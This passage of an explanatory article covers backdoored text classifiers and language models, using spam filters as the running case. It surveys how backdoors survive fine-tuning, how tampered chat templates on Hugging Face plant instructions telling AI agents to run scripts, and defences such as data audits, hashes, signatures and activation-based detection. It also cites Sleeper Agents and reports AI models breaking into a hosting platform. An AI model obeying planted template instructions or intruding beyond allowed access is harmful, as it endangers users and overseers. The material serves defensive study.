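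Li and colleagues attribute the fading to the backdoor's location in the model. Fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers, where ordinary poisoning puts the backdoor. In a test on film reviews, the lower layers of their fine-tuned model still reacted to the trigger, and the reaction weakened only in the top few layers. On spam, their layerwise method had a less consistent advantage than they suggest. They write that earlier methods fail at the learning rate they used, but BadNet and RIPPLe did as well as the layerwise method with a single trigger word when the attacker and the victim both used Ling-Spam.

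The word pair lasted better than the single word in every spam test, which surprised the researchers. They guess that the model has to learn a connection between the two words and that fine-tuning doesn't easily erase it. On film reviews, however, the pair did slightly worse than the single word. If they are right, a longer combination of words, such as the verse in the 2023 experiment, might also be hard to erase, but neither BERT study tested a whole sentence.

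### The learning rate

A higher learning rate erases more of a backdoor, because each step moves the shared weights further. When Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews at 2.5 times the original rate, the success rate of RIPPLES fell from 100% to 65%. When they also used smaller batches, BadNet's success rate fell from 100% to 39.5%. The faster training also lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor, from 92.9% to 90.9%.

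In Li and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the share of triggered reviews whose label BadNet and RIPPLe changed fell below 50% when fine-tuning used three and a half times the original learning rate. At five times the original rate, BadNet changed the label of 12% of triggered reviews, barely more than the 8.9% that a model without a backdoor got wrong. At higher rates, the model no longer learned the user's task properly.

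Both curves come from film reviews. For spam, Kurita and colleagues report no results at higher learning rates because training broke down, and Li and colleagues report only one rate. It is therefore unclear how much a higher rate alone would help a spam filter. A user choosing a rate for accuracy would also have no reason to pick one near the point of failure, unless they were fine-tuning to repair the model.

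### Larger language models

The version of BERT used in these studies has 110 million weights, while the language models that developers now adapt often have billions. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested three small models from more recent families. They planted backdoors that made each model refuse to answer when a film review contained the trigger, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. This resembles a company fine-tuning a borrowed spam filter on its own mail, because the clean data come from the task the attacker targeted.

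| Model | Weights | Success before clean fine-tuning | Success after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 100% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% |

These plain backdoors used rare tokens as triggers. The argument from the silent unit implies that they should have survived, but in two of the three models they almost disappeared. A trigger's absence from clean data therefore doesn't protect a backdoor if the rest of the rule depends on weights that the new task changes. The largest model had learned the rule poorly to begin with, which may have made it easier to lose. All the success rates are whole numbers, so each was probably measured on about 100 test inputs, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

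Other backdoors lasted longer. Cui and colleagues also tried an older method that edits the model's weights directly. Those backdoors initially worked on only 49% to 69% of reviews containing the trigger, but fine-tuning on clean data did not weaken them in two of the three models. A backdoor that the researchers designed to persist still worked on 99% to 100% of such reviews after two rounds of fine-tuning.

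The second round taught the models programming and arithmetic, with some clean film reviews mixed in to preserve the old skill. When the researchers left those reviews out of one model's training, backdoor persistence fell to 67%, but accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell from 88% to 81%. A user who tries to preserve a model's existing abilities may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, which they used as an agent that can handle files, email and bank transfers. Later fine-tuning erased about 56% of the backdoors. The researchers used that fine-tuning to install a second backdoor with a known trigger, as the first step of a repair, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often fine-tuning on a company's clean mail would erase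 a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues divide the remaining 44% into 19 backdoors that changed their effect, 10 that partly survived and 15 that survived intact. They print these figures as numbers of experiments, but the figures add up to 44, so they are more likely percentages. Where the effect changed, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's behaviour, so the model still recognised the trigger, as with the Swedish signs. In one example, the researchers found traces of the original trigger in the model's intermediate layers even after a further step had stopped the harmful behaviour.

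Some backdoors also survive training meant to make a model safe. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes the best-known case, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the triggered behaviour became slightly more frequent, though this may have been noise. Writing insecure code differs greatly from labelling mail, but the result suggests that even a large amount of further training may not remove a backdoor.

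### Adapters and frozen models

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many users leave the borrowed weights fixed and train a small add-on called an adapter. In LoRA, a common design, the weights of a layer become

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the borrowed matrix and B and A are two narrow matrices that the user trains. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the narrow matrices are 8 wide, the user trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

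LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged, so any backdoor an attacker has put in them is still there after fine-tuning. The adapter can offset the backdoor, but a user who later removes or replaces the adapter gets back the original weights, which still contain it. Huang and colleagues used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but their overall figures combine the two, so they don't show which erases more. An adapter downloaded from someone else is also a risk, because it can carry a backdoor and still do its job well, as *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) demonstrates.

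The option that takes the least computation is to freeze the whole borrowed model and train only a new final layer, much as the user did with the Swedish signs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Ripple Effect* with a new task unrelated to the backdoor. They planted a backdoor in BERT that made it classify film reviews beginning with "Trump" as negative. They then froze BERT and trained a new final layer to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Without the trigger, the model put about 6% of the entries under "Animal". When "Trump" replaced the first word, it put 99.88% of them there.

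The researchers call such side effects backdoor complications, and they found them in a text-message spam task as well. They measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the share of triggered messages that receive label x and Q(x) is the share of clean messages that do. A value of zero means that the trigger leaves the proportions unchanged. If a filter normally labels half the messages spam and the trigger pushes every message to one label, D is ln 2, or 0.69.

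| Effect of "Trump" on the text-message spam task (D) | BERT | BART | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted to make reviews "positive" | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Backdoor planted to make reviews "negative" | 1.14 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.21 |

BART showed almost no change, but the values of 1.14 and 1.21 are possible only if most triggered messages moved to a label that the filter normally gave to fewer than a third of messages. The measure doesn't show which label this was. A backdoor meant for film reviews could therefore let spam through or block legitimate messages without the attacker having planned either.

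These side effects can reveal a backdoor, because a user has good reason to distrust a model that gives the same label to every message mentioning one politician. *Backdoor Complications* (2026), a study from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, found such effects to be widespread across three pre-trained models and 15 datasets. The models lumped texts containing the trigger into arbitrary classes. The study also found that an attacker can suppress the side effects without stopping the backdoor from working on its intended task.

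Even without that precaution, a user will notice a side effect only if the test messages include the trigger, which is much more likely for "Trump" than for an obscure quotation. Testing a model before adapting it is not enough either, because some backdoors stay dormant until the user adapts the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a laboratory attack of this kind on image classifiers.

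## How a tampered model can reach its user

A backdoor does no harm until somebody gets the poisoned data or weights into a filter that people use. Gu and colleagues called this route the model supply chain, by analogy with supply chains for physical goods. It consists of the people, data, code, files and services through which a model reaches its user. An attacker who contributes mail to a public collection has much less control over the resulting model than one who runs the training.

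### From the mail collection to the running filter

A company might build a spam filter from a public mail corpus, its employees' spam reports and a pre-trained language model, and pay a contractor to train it. Another might send all its mail through a hosted filtering service. The table shows who could tamper at each step.

| Step | Who could tamper | What they control | What the user can inspect |
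|---|---|---|---|
| Public mail corpus | maintainer, contributor, operator of a download site | some or all messages and labels | every message and label |
| Labels from users | anyone with a mailbox on the system | labels of the mail they receive | messages, labels and who reported them |
| Outsourced training | contractor, one of its employees, an intruder | data, labels, code and weights | finished weights, and any data the company supplied |
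| Pre-trained model | publisher, or someone who republishes a converted copy | weights | weights, rarely the training data |
| Adapter | its publisher | a small set of added weights | those weights |
| Model repository | impostor, account thief, intruder at the host | the files on offer | the downloaded files |
| Hosted service | provider, its staff and its suppliers | everything | the service's verdicts |

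An attacker who poisons a public corpus has to choose the trigger phrase in advance and wait for someone to use the corpus, without knowing who that will be or whether text cleaning will delete the phrase. But the attack takes little work, since the 2023 experiment probably needed only 73 relabelled messages. In its 2025 taxonomy (Vassilev et al.), NIST warns that even an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

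Legitimate differences between copies of a corpus make tampering harder to notice. The two cleaned versions of the SpamAssassin corpus mentioned earlier differ by about 600 spam messages. A company that receives a cleaned copy can't tell from the message count whether cleaning was the only change. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, doesn't help either, because any cleaning changes the hash.

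User reports give outsiders a power that the SpamBayes attackers lacked. Someone with a mailbox on the system can press "not spam", and if the filter learns from that button, they can flip labels. The number of poisoned messages they add is roughly

k = accounts × reports per account per week × weeks × share of reports that enter training

In a hypothetical case, five accounts that each make four false reports a week would add 80 poisoned messages to the training data in eight weeks if half the reports were used. No public source gives the real share of reports that a commercial filter uses for training. A system that requires several people to agree on a label is less exposed than one that accepts each user's labels for their own mail.

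NIST describes the same weakness in systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain these systems on data from daily operation, so an attacker who can imitate a faulty sensor can influence the next version. NIST also calls clean-label poisoning a realistic threat wherever labelling happens outside the training process. It gives the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus software supplies the label.

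The contractor who trains the model has the widest access, as in BadNets. Even if the contractor's managers are honest, a single employee or an intruder with a stolen password could do the same damage. NIST lists control of the source code as a separate capability from control of the data or the labels. A company that supplied clean messages and later finds them unchanged therefore knows only that the stored messages are clean, and would also have to check the code that read them.

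A finished spam filter from a stranger is a greater risk to a company than a general language model that the company fine-tunes itself. Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, especially if the attacker didn't have the company's mail, but a company that uses a finished filter may not train it further.

Many downloads are also copies that a third party has converted. GGUF, for example, is a file format for running language models on ordinary computers. Its files usually contain a quantised model, whose weights someone has rounded to save space. According to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, quantising can make a model 50% to 75% smaller. It also changes almost every byte, so the user can't verify the copy by comparing its hash with the original publisher's. The user has to trust both the organisation that trained the model and the person who converted it.

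Adapters create a similar gap. An attacker can put a backdoor in an adapter without access to the base model, and a user who checks the base model's hash will still get a match.

A customer of a hosted filtering service has no model file to check. The provider can also replace the model at any time, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The customer has to rely on the contract, outside audits and its own record of the spam that gets through. Outsiders have fewer opportunities to tamper with a hosted filter, but they can still try to evade it. NIST mentions researchers who got past the email protection of Proofpoint, a security company, by training a substitute model and studying it.

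### The Caffe Model Zoo in 2017

Gu and colleagues examined how pre-trained models reached users of Caffe, a popular program for building image-recognition networks. Caffe's Model Zoo was a public wiki page that listed 39 of these models. Each entry typically linked to a short description with the model's name, the address of its weights on another server, and a SHA-1 hash. Caffe's download script compared the hash of the file it received with the published one.

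Gu and colleagues identified several ways an attacker could get a backdoored model to users. The attacker could edit the wiki to add the model or redirect an existing entry to it, and publish a matching hash so that the download script would report no problem. The attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or replace the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted. In those two cases the hash would no longer match, but a user who downloaded the file by hand might not check it.

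The audit by Gu and colleagues suggested that users often didn't check the hashes of models they downloaded. It found 22 linked descriptions with no hash. The published hash of one model, Network in Network, didn't match the file that users received. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues found no sign of an attack and suspected that the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash.

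One unreported mismatch is weak evidence about users in general, since some may have noticed it and said nothing. But users of the models without hashes had nothing to check. The effects of tampering could also have spread beyond Caffe, because scripts converted its models for use in at least six other programs. Gu and colleagues recommended that users obtain models from trusted sources over secure channels, and that repositories require digital signatures.

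### What Hugging Face checks now

Hugging Face has taken the Model Zoo's place. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there in November 2026, about 84,000 times the number of entries the Model Zoo had.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file at each commit (a saved set of changes to a repository). However, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a report from a German AI news site, cites the platform's documentation for a size limit of 2 GB. The standard version of BERT, with 110 million weights of four bytes each, is under that limit at about 440 MB. A model with nine billion weights is over it, at about 4.5 GB even with half a byte per weight.

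Much of the scanning concerns pickle, the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file contains instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that run any program. Hugging Face lists the outside functions that each pickle file calls and highlights suspicious ones, but it warns that the check isn't foolproof and leaves the final judgement to the user.

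Other companies have added scanners. ClamAV, the free antivirus program that Hugging Face uses, once missed pickle attacks, but Cisco says it can now detect them. VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files, announced a collaboration with Hugging Face. The security company JFrog also supplies a scanner. It analyses the code inside model files because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, such code isn't always malicious.

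These scans look for malicious code. A spam filter that has learned to treat a verse as a sign of ham contains none, because the backdoor is in its weights, which are numbers stored in an ordinary file.

An attacker could also break into the site that hosts the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026 through the software that processes datasets. An intruder who can change stored files can tamper with a model without impersonating its publisher or stealing an account.

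### Malicious code, altered templates and learned backdoors

News reports describe as "backdoored" or "poisoned" several kinds of tampered model, which differ in what the attacker changed and what a defender should look for.

Malicious code may be in a pickle file or in a separate program that comes with the model. It runs on the user's computer and can steal passwords whether or not the model works.

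A chat template is a small program that assembles the user's message and any standing instructions into a language model's input, so altering the template changes the text the model receives. Pillar Security (2025) showed that an attacker can hide conditional instructions in the template of a GGUF file, without changing the model's weights, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears.

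A company that asks a chat model to judge whether each email is spam could be vulnerable to a tampered chat template. An extra instruction in the template to answer "ham" whenever a certain phrase appeared would have the same effect as the backdoor in the 2023 experiment, without any poisoned training. The instruction would be much easier to find than that backdoor because it is readable text. The user should read the template in the downloaded file, since Pillar Security found that a repository's web page could display a different one. BERT and LSTM classifiers don't normally use a chat template, so this attack doesn't apply to them.

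A learned backdoor is in the model's weights, so it doesn't require any change to the code or the template. The incidents that security researchers reported on Hugging Face in 2026 involved tampered code or templates instead.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (March 2026), by the pseudonymous analyst halaali198, describes a repository that supposedly held a language model. It held no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days. When it was discovered, every scanner on the platform had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Any acceptance test would have exposed the model as fake, but only after loading the file had given the attacker access.

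In May, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared on Hugging Face. The genuine model, released in April, is unrelated to spam; it finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the fake repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added instructions to run an accompanying program. On Windows, that program downloaded software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same program in six repositories from another account.

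The fake reached first place on the platform's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two machine-like patterns. The episode is a good reason not to treat popularity as evidence of safety. The number of victims is unknown. In a separate campaign in late November, operators of fake game-cheat pages on GitHub and Hugging Face gave each other's GitHub repositories about 340,000 stars, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

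In a November scan, Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The headline gives this figure as "2400+ victims", although Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the number of downloads is not the number of people.

Three of the five had altered templates. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

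The other two, from the account Mir2k, combined an altered template with malicious code. The attacker had placed a Windows program in the file after the weights, where model-running software doesn't read. The altered template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the program. Loading the model was harmless, and the attack depended on a user copying and running the command. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that antivirus and pickle scanners had not flagged the live files.

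| 2026 case | Malicious code | Altered template | Learned backdoor reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model | yes, in the model file | no | no |
| Fake Privacy Filter | yes, in an accompanying program | no | no |
| Two Mir2k models | yes, after the weights | yes | no |
| Three other GGUF models | only in a script the agent would fetch | yes | no |

These cases show that attackers use model repositories and that people download files from strangers. A supplier of backdoored spam filters would also rely on such repositories and downloads. But none of the models was a spam filter, and the cases are not evidence that anyone has planted a learned backdoor in one.

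The small number in the November scan, five repositories out of 3.27 million, doesn't show that learned backdoors are rare either. Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the models, and a backdoor in the weights would have left no trace of either kind. A victim might not recognise one, because it would look like a few spam messages that the filter had missed. On the other hand, criminals may prefer malware, because stolen passwords and wallets are worth money immediately, while a backdoored spam filter is useful to an attacker only if the right organisation installs it.

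### Safe file formats

The simplest protection against malicious pickle files is a format that can't contain instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores arrays of numbers with their names and sizes. Düzgün explains that its loader also rejects a file if the declared arrays don't fill it exactly. An attacker therefore can't append a program the way Mir2k did with GGUF.

The safetensors format protects only the weights file. A model can still come with a chat template in a separate file, or with custom Python code, which was the entry point in the fake Privacy Filter. Loading software usually asks for permission before it runs such code, but this check has failed. Infosecurity Magazine describes flaws that let a repository bypass it in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for building image-generation systems. Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0, on 1 May 2026. The security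 firm that found them also reported a similar flaw in transformers, the library that developers commonly use to load BERT.

A safe file format has no effect on a learned backdoor. Saving the 2023 filter's weights as safetensors would not change their values, so the filter would give the same answers.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, the usual choice today, gives 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. A change to one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. (SHA-1, which the Model Zoo used, no longer has this strength, since researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.) A user checks that

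H(downloaded file) = published hash

A hash check is only as trustworthy as the source of the published hash. If the hash is on the same page as the file, anyone who can edit the page can change both.

Hashes are also useful after an incident. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious GGUF repositories, but KIberblick found that one of the files was still available through Ollama, a service for downloading and running models. The journalists could identify the file without downloading it because the hash in Ollama's listing matched the one Düzgün had published.

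A user can record the hash of a version they have examined and refuse any other. This would have helped with the Mir2k models, whose uploader added the malicious templates two to four days after the first upload. Someone who had kept the early version would still have had the hidden program on disk, but not the template used to tell people to run it. But a hash doesn't cover anything a file fetches later. The program in the fake Privacy Filter got its commands from a web page, so the attacker could change the attack without changing the repository.

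A digital signature adds proof of who published the file. The publisher has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the publisher computes

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

and releases s with the file. The user then runs

Verify(public key, H(file), s)

which succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the holder of the private key made the signature. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue in this way. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for model signing that covers a model's whole set of files with one signature. If the signer includes the chat template or the tokeniser's settings, replacing either one breaks the signature even if the weights stay the same.

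Hugging Face lets users sign commits. Without a signature, a person who can upload to a repository can put someone else's name and email address on a change. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* explains that the platform checks the signature against the key in the author's profile and shows a "Verified" badge if they match. The badge ties the commit to an account, but an attacker can also open an account and add a key, so a user still has to know which account belongs to the real publisher, ideally by following a link from the publisher's own website.

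### A valid signature on a backdoored filter

Suppose a reputable contractor trains a spam filter for a company. One employee adds the Pascal quotation to 73 spam messages and relabels them as ham. Training then proceeds as usual. The contractor's release system computes the hash of the finished weights, signs it with the contractor's key, and sends the filter to the company.

The company verifies the signature and correctly concludes that the file came from the contractor and that nobody has changed it since. The filter scores 97.9% in the acceptance test, as in the 2023 experiment, but it lets through almost every spam message that ends with the quotation. The employee changed the training data before the contractor computed the hash, so the signature covers the backdoor along with the rest of the weights.

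Hugging Face makes the same distinction in its advice on signed commits, which guarantee a file's origin but not its safety. In this example, the signature still rules out tampering between the contractor and the company, and if the company later discovers the backdoor, the signature lets it prove which file the contractor delivered.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of the parts that went into a product. Software companies use them to find out which of their programs contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, can also describe models and datasets. For the company's spam filter, a useful list would include:

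- the pre-trained model and any adapter, with their publishers, versions and hashes
- each mail collection, with its source, date and hash before and after cleaning
- who supplied the labels, and by what rule user reports entered the training set
- the cleaning and training code, the library versions and the training settings
- the chat template, if the filter uses one

If someone later discovers that a corpus was poisoned, the company can search its lists of training corpora to see which filters used it. Without a list, it would have to ask the contractor, who may not remember.

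The list is still only the supplier's statement. A contractor could deliberately leave out the 73 altered messages, or might not know about them. A signature on the list identifies who made it but doesn't prove that it is complete.

The company can test some statements about how a filter was trained. If it has the listed data, code and settings, it can repeat the training and compare the two filters. This takes little computing for a small network and a few thousand messages. Training often involves random choices and small rounding differences, so the weights may not match exactly, and the company would have to compare the filters' answers instead. Retraining could expose a contractor who had used different data or edited the weights. If the listed data are themselves poisoned, the new filter will probably learn the same backdoor and agree with the old one.

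### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

The NIST taxonomy is non-binding guidance. According to the OECD's summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and adds supply-chain attacks for generative AI. The advice most relevant to an ordinary spam filter is therefore under poisoning, although a classifier can have as many suppliers as a chatbot.

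To counter poisoning that degrades a whole model, NIST recommends cleaning the training data and using training methods that limit the influence of bad examples. It also suggests keeping provenance and integrity records for datasets after cleaning. The order matters because a hash can reveal later changes to a dataset but can't detect poison that was already there when the hash was made.

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data and of pre-trained components, the two main routes by which a backdoor reaches a filter. The European Commission also lists duties on dataset quality, activity logs and technical documentation. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Those for uses such as recruitment and law enforcement will apply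 from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

These duties do not apply to spam filters. The European Commission names them as an example of minimal-risk AI, for which the Act introduces no rules. The Council of the EU puts them in the same category, as does *Risk levels* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The classification depends on a system's purpose, so a similar text classifier could be high-risk if a company used it to sort job applications.

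A spam filter built on a large language model may benefit indirectly from the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of these models must publish a summary of their training data that names the large datasets and the most important internet domains. The summary is a very coarse bill of materials and would not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

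## Checking the training data and the model before use

Signatures and lists of components can't show whether a spam filter contains a backdoor, so a careful company has to examine the filter itself or the mail used to train it. The training mail is the best evidence, but a company that downloaded a finished filter has only the weights, and a customer of a hosted service has only the filter's verdicts.

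### Phrases that appear only in ham

An attacker who plants a phrase has to repeat it, and nearly every copy has to be in a message labelled ham. A program can look for this pattern by listing every sequence of, say, six words in the training mail and working out its label purity:

label purity(w) = (messages containing w that have its most common label) / (all messages containing w)

Li and colleagues applied this measure to single words in film reviews and found that otherwise rare trigger words stood out clearly. The measure works the same way for phrases.

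Purity is weak evidence of poisoning when a phrase is rare, because a rare phrase may appear only in ham by chance. About 81% of the training messages in the 2023 experiment were labelled ham after the poisoning, so a phrase in five unrelated messages has a 36% chance of appearing only in ham. For a phrase in 73 unrelated messages, the chance is about one in three million.

Ordinary mail also contains phrases that appear only in ham, such as the footer of a newsletter. To tell these from a trigger, the company can train a filter on the suspect mail and test it on each message with and without the phrase. The filter should still classify a newsletter as ham without its footer, but it should classify a loan advertisement as spam once the planted verse is removed. The backdoored filter in the verse experiment caught 93% of ordinary test spam, so this comparison might expose about 68 of the 73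 poisoned messages. It would expose fewer if the filter had memorised individual training messages.

Li and colleagues' defence, BFClass, ends with a comparison of this kind. It first uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect words that another model has swapped into a text, to score every word in each training text. BFClass picks the word in each text that fits its surroundings worst, then counts how often it picks each word in texts with the same label. A word remains under suspicion if its count exceeds the smallest number of poisoned texts that could have planted a working backdoor, according to the linear formula given earlier.

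Li and colleagues tested BFClass on two sets of film reviews and one set of Yelp reviews. They used five trigger words at a time and inserted each into 1% of the training texts. BFClass found all the trigger words and removed about 95% of the poisoned texts, with few false alarms.

They tested only single words, though. A quotation at the end of an email is normal English, so ELECTRA may not flag it. The straight-line formula also comes from BERT and film reviews, and a spam filter would need its own.

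### Labels that do not fit the text

Another approach is to look for false labels. In *WeDef*, Jin, Wang and Shang (2022) start with a few words that the user considers typical of each class. They train a rough classifier on these words and the training texts, without the suspect labels. It can't learn the attacker's rule, because that rule exists only in the labels. They then treat a text as reliable if the classifier's prediction matches its label.

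Suppose the rough classifier has accuracy A, and ε is the poison rate as a share of all texts. It agrees with the label of an untouched text whenever it is right. It agrees with a flipped label only when it is wrong. Therefore

share of texts kept = (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A)

poison rate among the kept texts = ε(1 − A) / (share of texts kept)

If 5% of the training texts are poisoned and a check correctly classifies 80% of both the poisoned and the clean texts, discarding the texts it flags leaves the user with 77% of the texts and lowers the poison rate to 1.3%.

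In the 2023 experiment's training set, a rough classifier of that quality would miss about 15 of the 73 poisoned messages. Nobody has tested whether 15 are enough to plant the backdoor. The classifier would also reject nearly 700 good messages, mostly those that are hard to classify and therefore useful for training. Jin and colleagues add two steps to reduce both problems. They first train a better classifier on the reliable texts and use it to recover some of the rejected ones. They then train another model to tell rejected texts from reliable ones, and this model can learn to recognize the trigger itself. They tested the method on film reviews and news, with words, sentences and grammatical constructions as triggers. Models trained on the cleaned data performed almost as well as models trained on untampered data.

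A company that already has a spam filter trained on other mail could use it instead of a rough classifier. If the filter is 97% accurate, it will classify about 104 of the 3,480 untouched messages differently from their labels. It should do the same for most, but not all, of the 73 falsely labelled messages, because the phrases make spam look more like ham. At the rates for the clean models in the 2023 experiment, it would flag about 64 of the 73 if the phrase were the verse, or 55 if it were the Pascal quotation. Someone could read all the flagged messages, fewer than 170, in an afternoon.

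Correcting the false labels is better than deleting the messages. If the reader deleted the 64 messages with the verse, the filter would still learn from the remaining nine that the verse means ham. If the reader relabelled the 64 as spam instead, they would outnumber those nine, and the filter would learn that the verse means spam.

Checking for wrong labels doesn't work against clean-label poisoning, where every label is correct. A search for repeated phrases can still find a fixed trigger phrase, but comparing messages with and without the phrase doesn't help, because the messages containing it really are ham.

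### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

A backdoored filter passes ordinary ham because of its words and poisoned spam because of the trigger, so the values computed inside the network may differ even when the output is the same. Two standard methods check the training mail for this difference, and both require a filter trained on the suspect data.

Activation clustering works as follows:

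1. Run every training message labelled ham through the filter and record the outputs of its last hidden layer. In the 2023 network, that would be 20 numbers per message.
2. If the layer is large, compress the numbers to a few dimensions.
3. Divide the messages into two groups with k-means, a method that places two centres, assigns each message to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes.
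4. Read some messages from each group. If one group is small and consists of spam, correct or remove those messages and train again.

K-means always produces two groups, even from clean mail, and it may separate newsletters from personal messages instead of poisoned messages from the rest. It looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between messages and their centres. For N messages and two groups with shares ε and 1 − ε, whose centres are a distance d apart, the reduction is

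N × ε(1 − ε) × d²

An even split between newsletters and personal mail has ε(1 − ε) = 0.25, where ε is the share of messages in one group. The 73 poisoned messages were 2.5% of the mail labelled ham, so separating them from the rest gives about 0.025. For clustering to make that split instead, the poisoned messages would have to be about 3.2 times as far from the rest as newsletters are from personal mail. If 20% of the mail labelled ham were poisoned, 1.25 times as far would be enough. Clustering is therefore much better at finding heavy poisoning than light poisoning.

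Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry described in 2018, use the same recorded numbers without dividing the messages into groups. The defender subtracts the average from each message's list of numbers, finds the direction v in which the lists vary most, and scores message i by

score = ((aᵢ − average) · v)²

where aᵢ is its list of numbers. Poisoned messages that are far from the rest stretch the data in their own direction, so v points towards them and they get the highest scores. The defender removes the top-scoring messages and trains again. The stretch is again proportional to ε(1 − ε)d², so light poisoning may not stand out against the natural variety of legitimate mail. The defender also has to guess how many messages to remove.

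Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, adapt this idea to judge one text at a time. Their detector needs the model's internal values and a small set of clean texts. It selects the three layers that best separate the classes and measures how far a text's values are from the clean average. It also measures how the values change from one layer to the next. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the separate directions of change, from largest to smallest, the second score is

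s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

A value near 1 means the text moves through the network in almost a single direction, possibly because of a trigger. The detector combines the two scores and flags texts that score above a cut-off, which is set so that about 5% of clean texts are also flagged.

Hu and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on four models, using film reviews, Yelp reviews and news. On average the detector missed 6.34% of texts containing a trigger and flagged 5.90% of clean texts. These rates varied widely, as the results for film reviews show.

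| Trigger | Missed, BERT (%) | Missed, Llama 3.2 3B (%) | Clean texts flagged, both models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.0 | 32.1 | 5.4 to 7.6 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 to 7.6 |
| Biblical style | 32.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 to 6.4 |
| Grammatical construction | 44.0 | 24.1 | 6.2 to 8.5 |

The results are very good for fixed sentences, which are the closest equivalent of the verse. But Hu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training texts, about ten times the likely rate in the 2023 experiment, and a trigger that the model has learned more thoroughly may leave clearer traces.

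The detector was designed for texts that arrive while a model is in use. A company could also apply it to training mail, but more of the alarms would be false than correct. At the average rates, the 2023 training set would produce about 68 correct alarms and 205 false ones. The company would still have to read only about 273 messages instead of 3,553.

### Words with too much influence

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, look for words that have an unusually strong effect on the attacker's label. They first train a temporary model on part of the suspect data, with equal numbers of texts from each class. For every text with the target label, they remove one word at a time and record the change in the model's score for that label:

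influence of w in text x = score(x) − score(x without w)

They average this over all the texts that contain the word. They treat any word whose average exceeds a chosen percentile as suspect, and delete every text that contains it and has the target label. They then discard the temporary model and train a new one on the remaining texts. The procedure increases training time by 19% to 32%.

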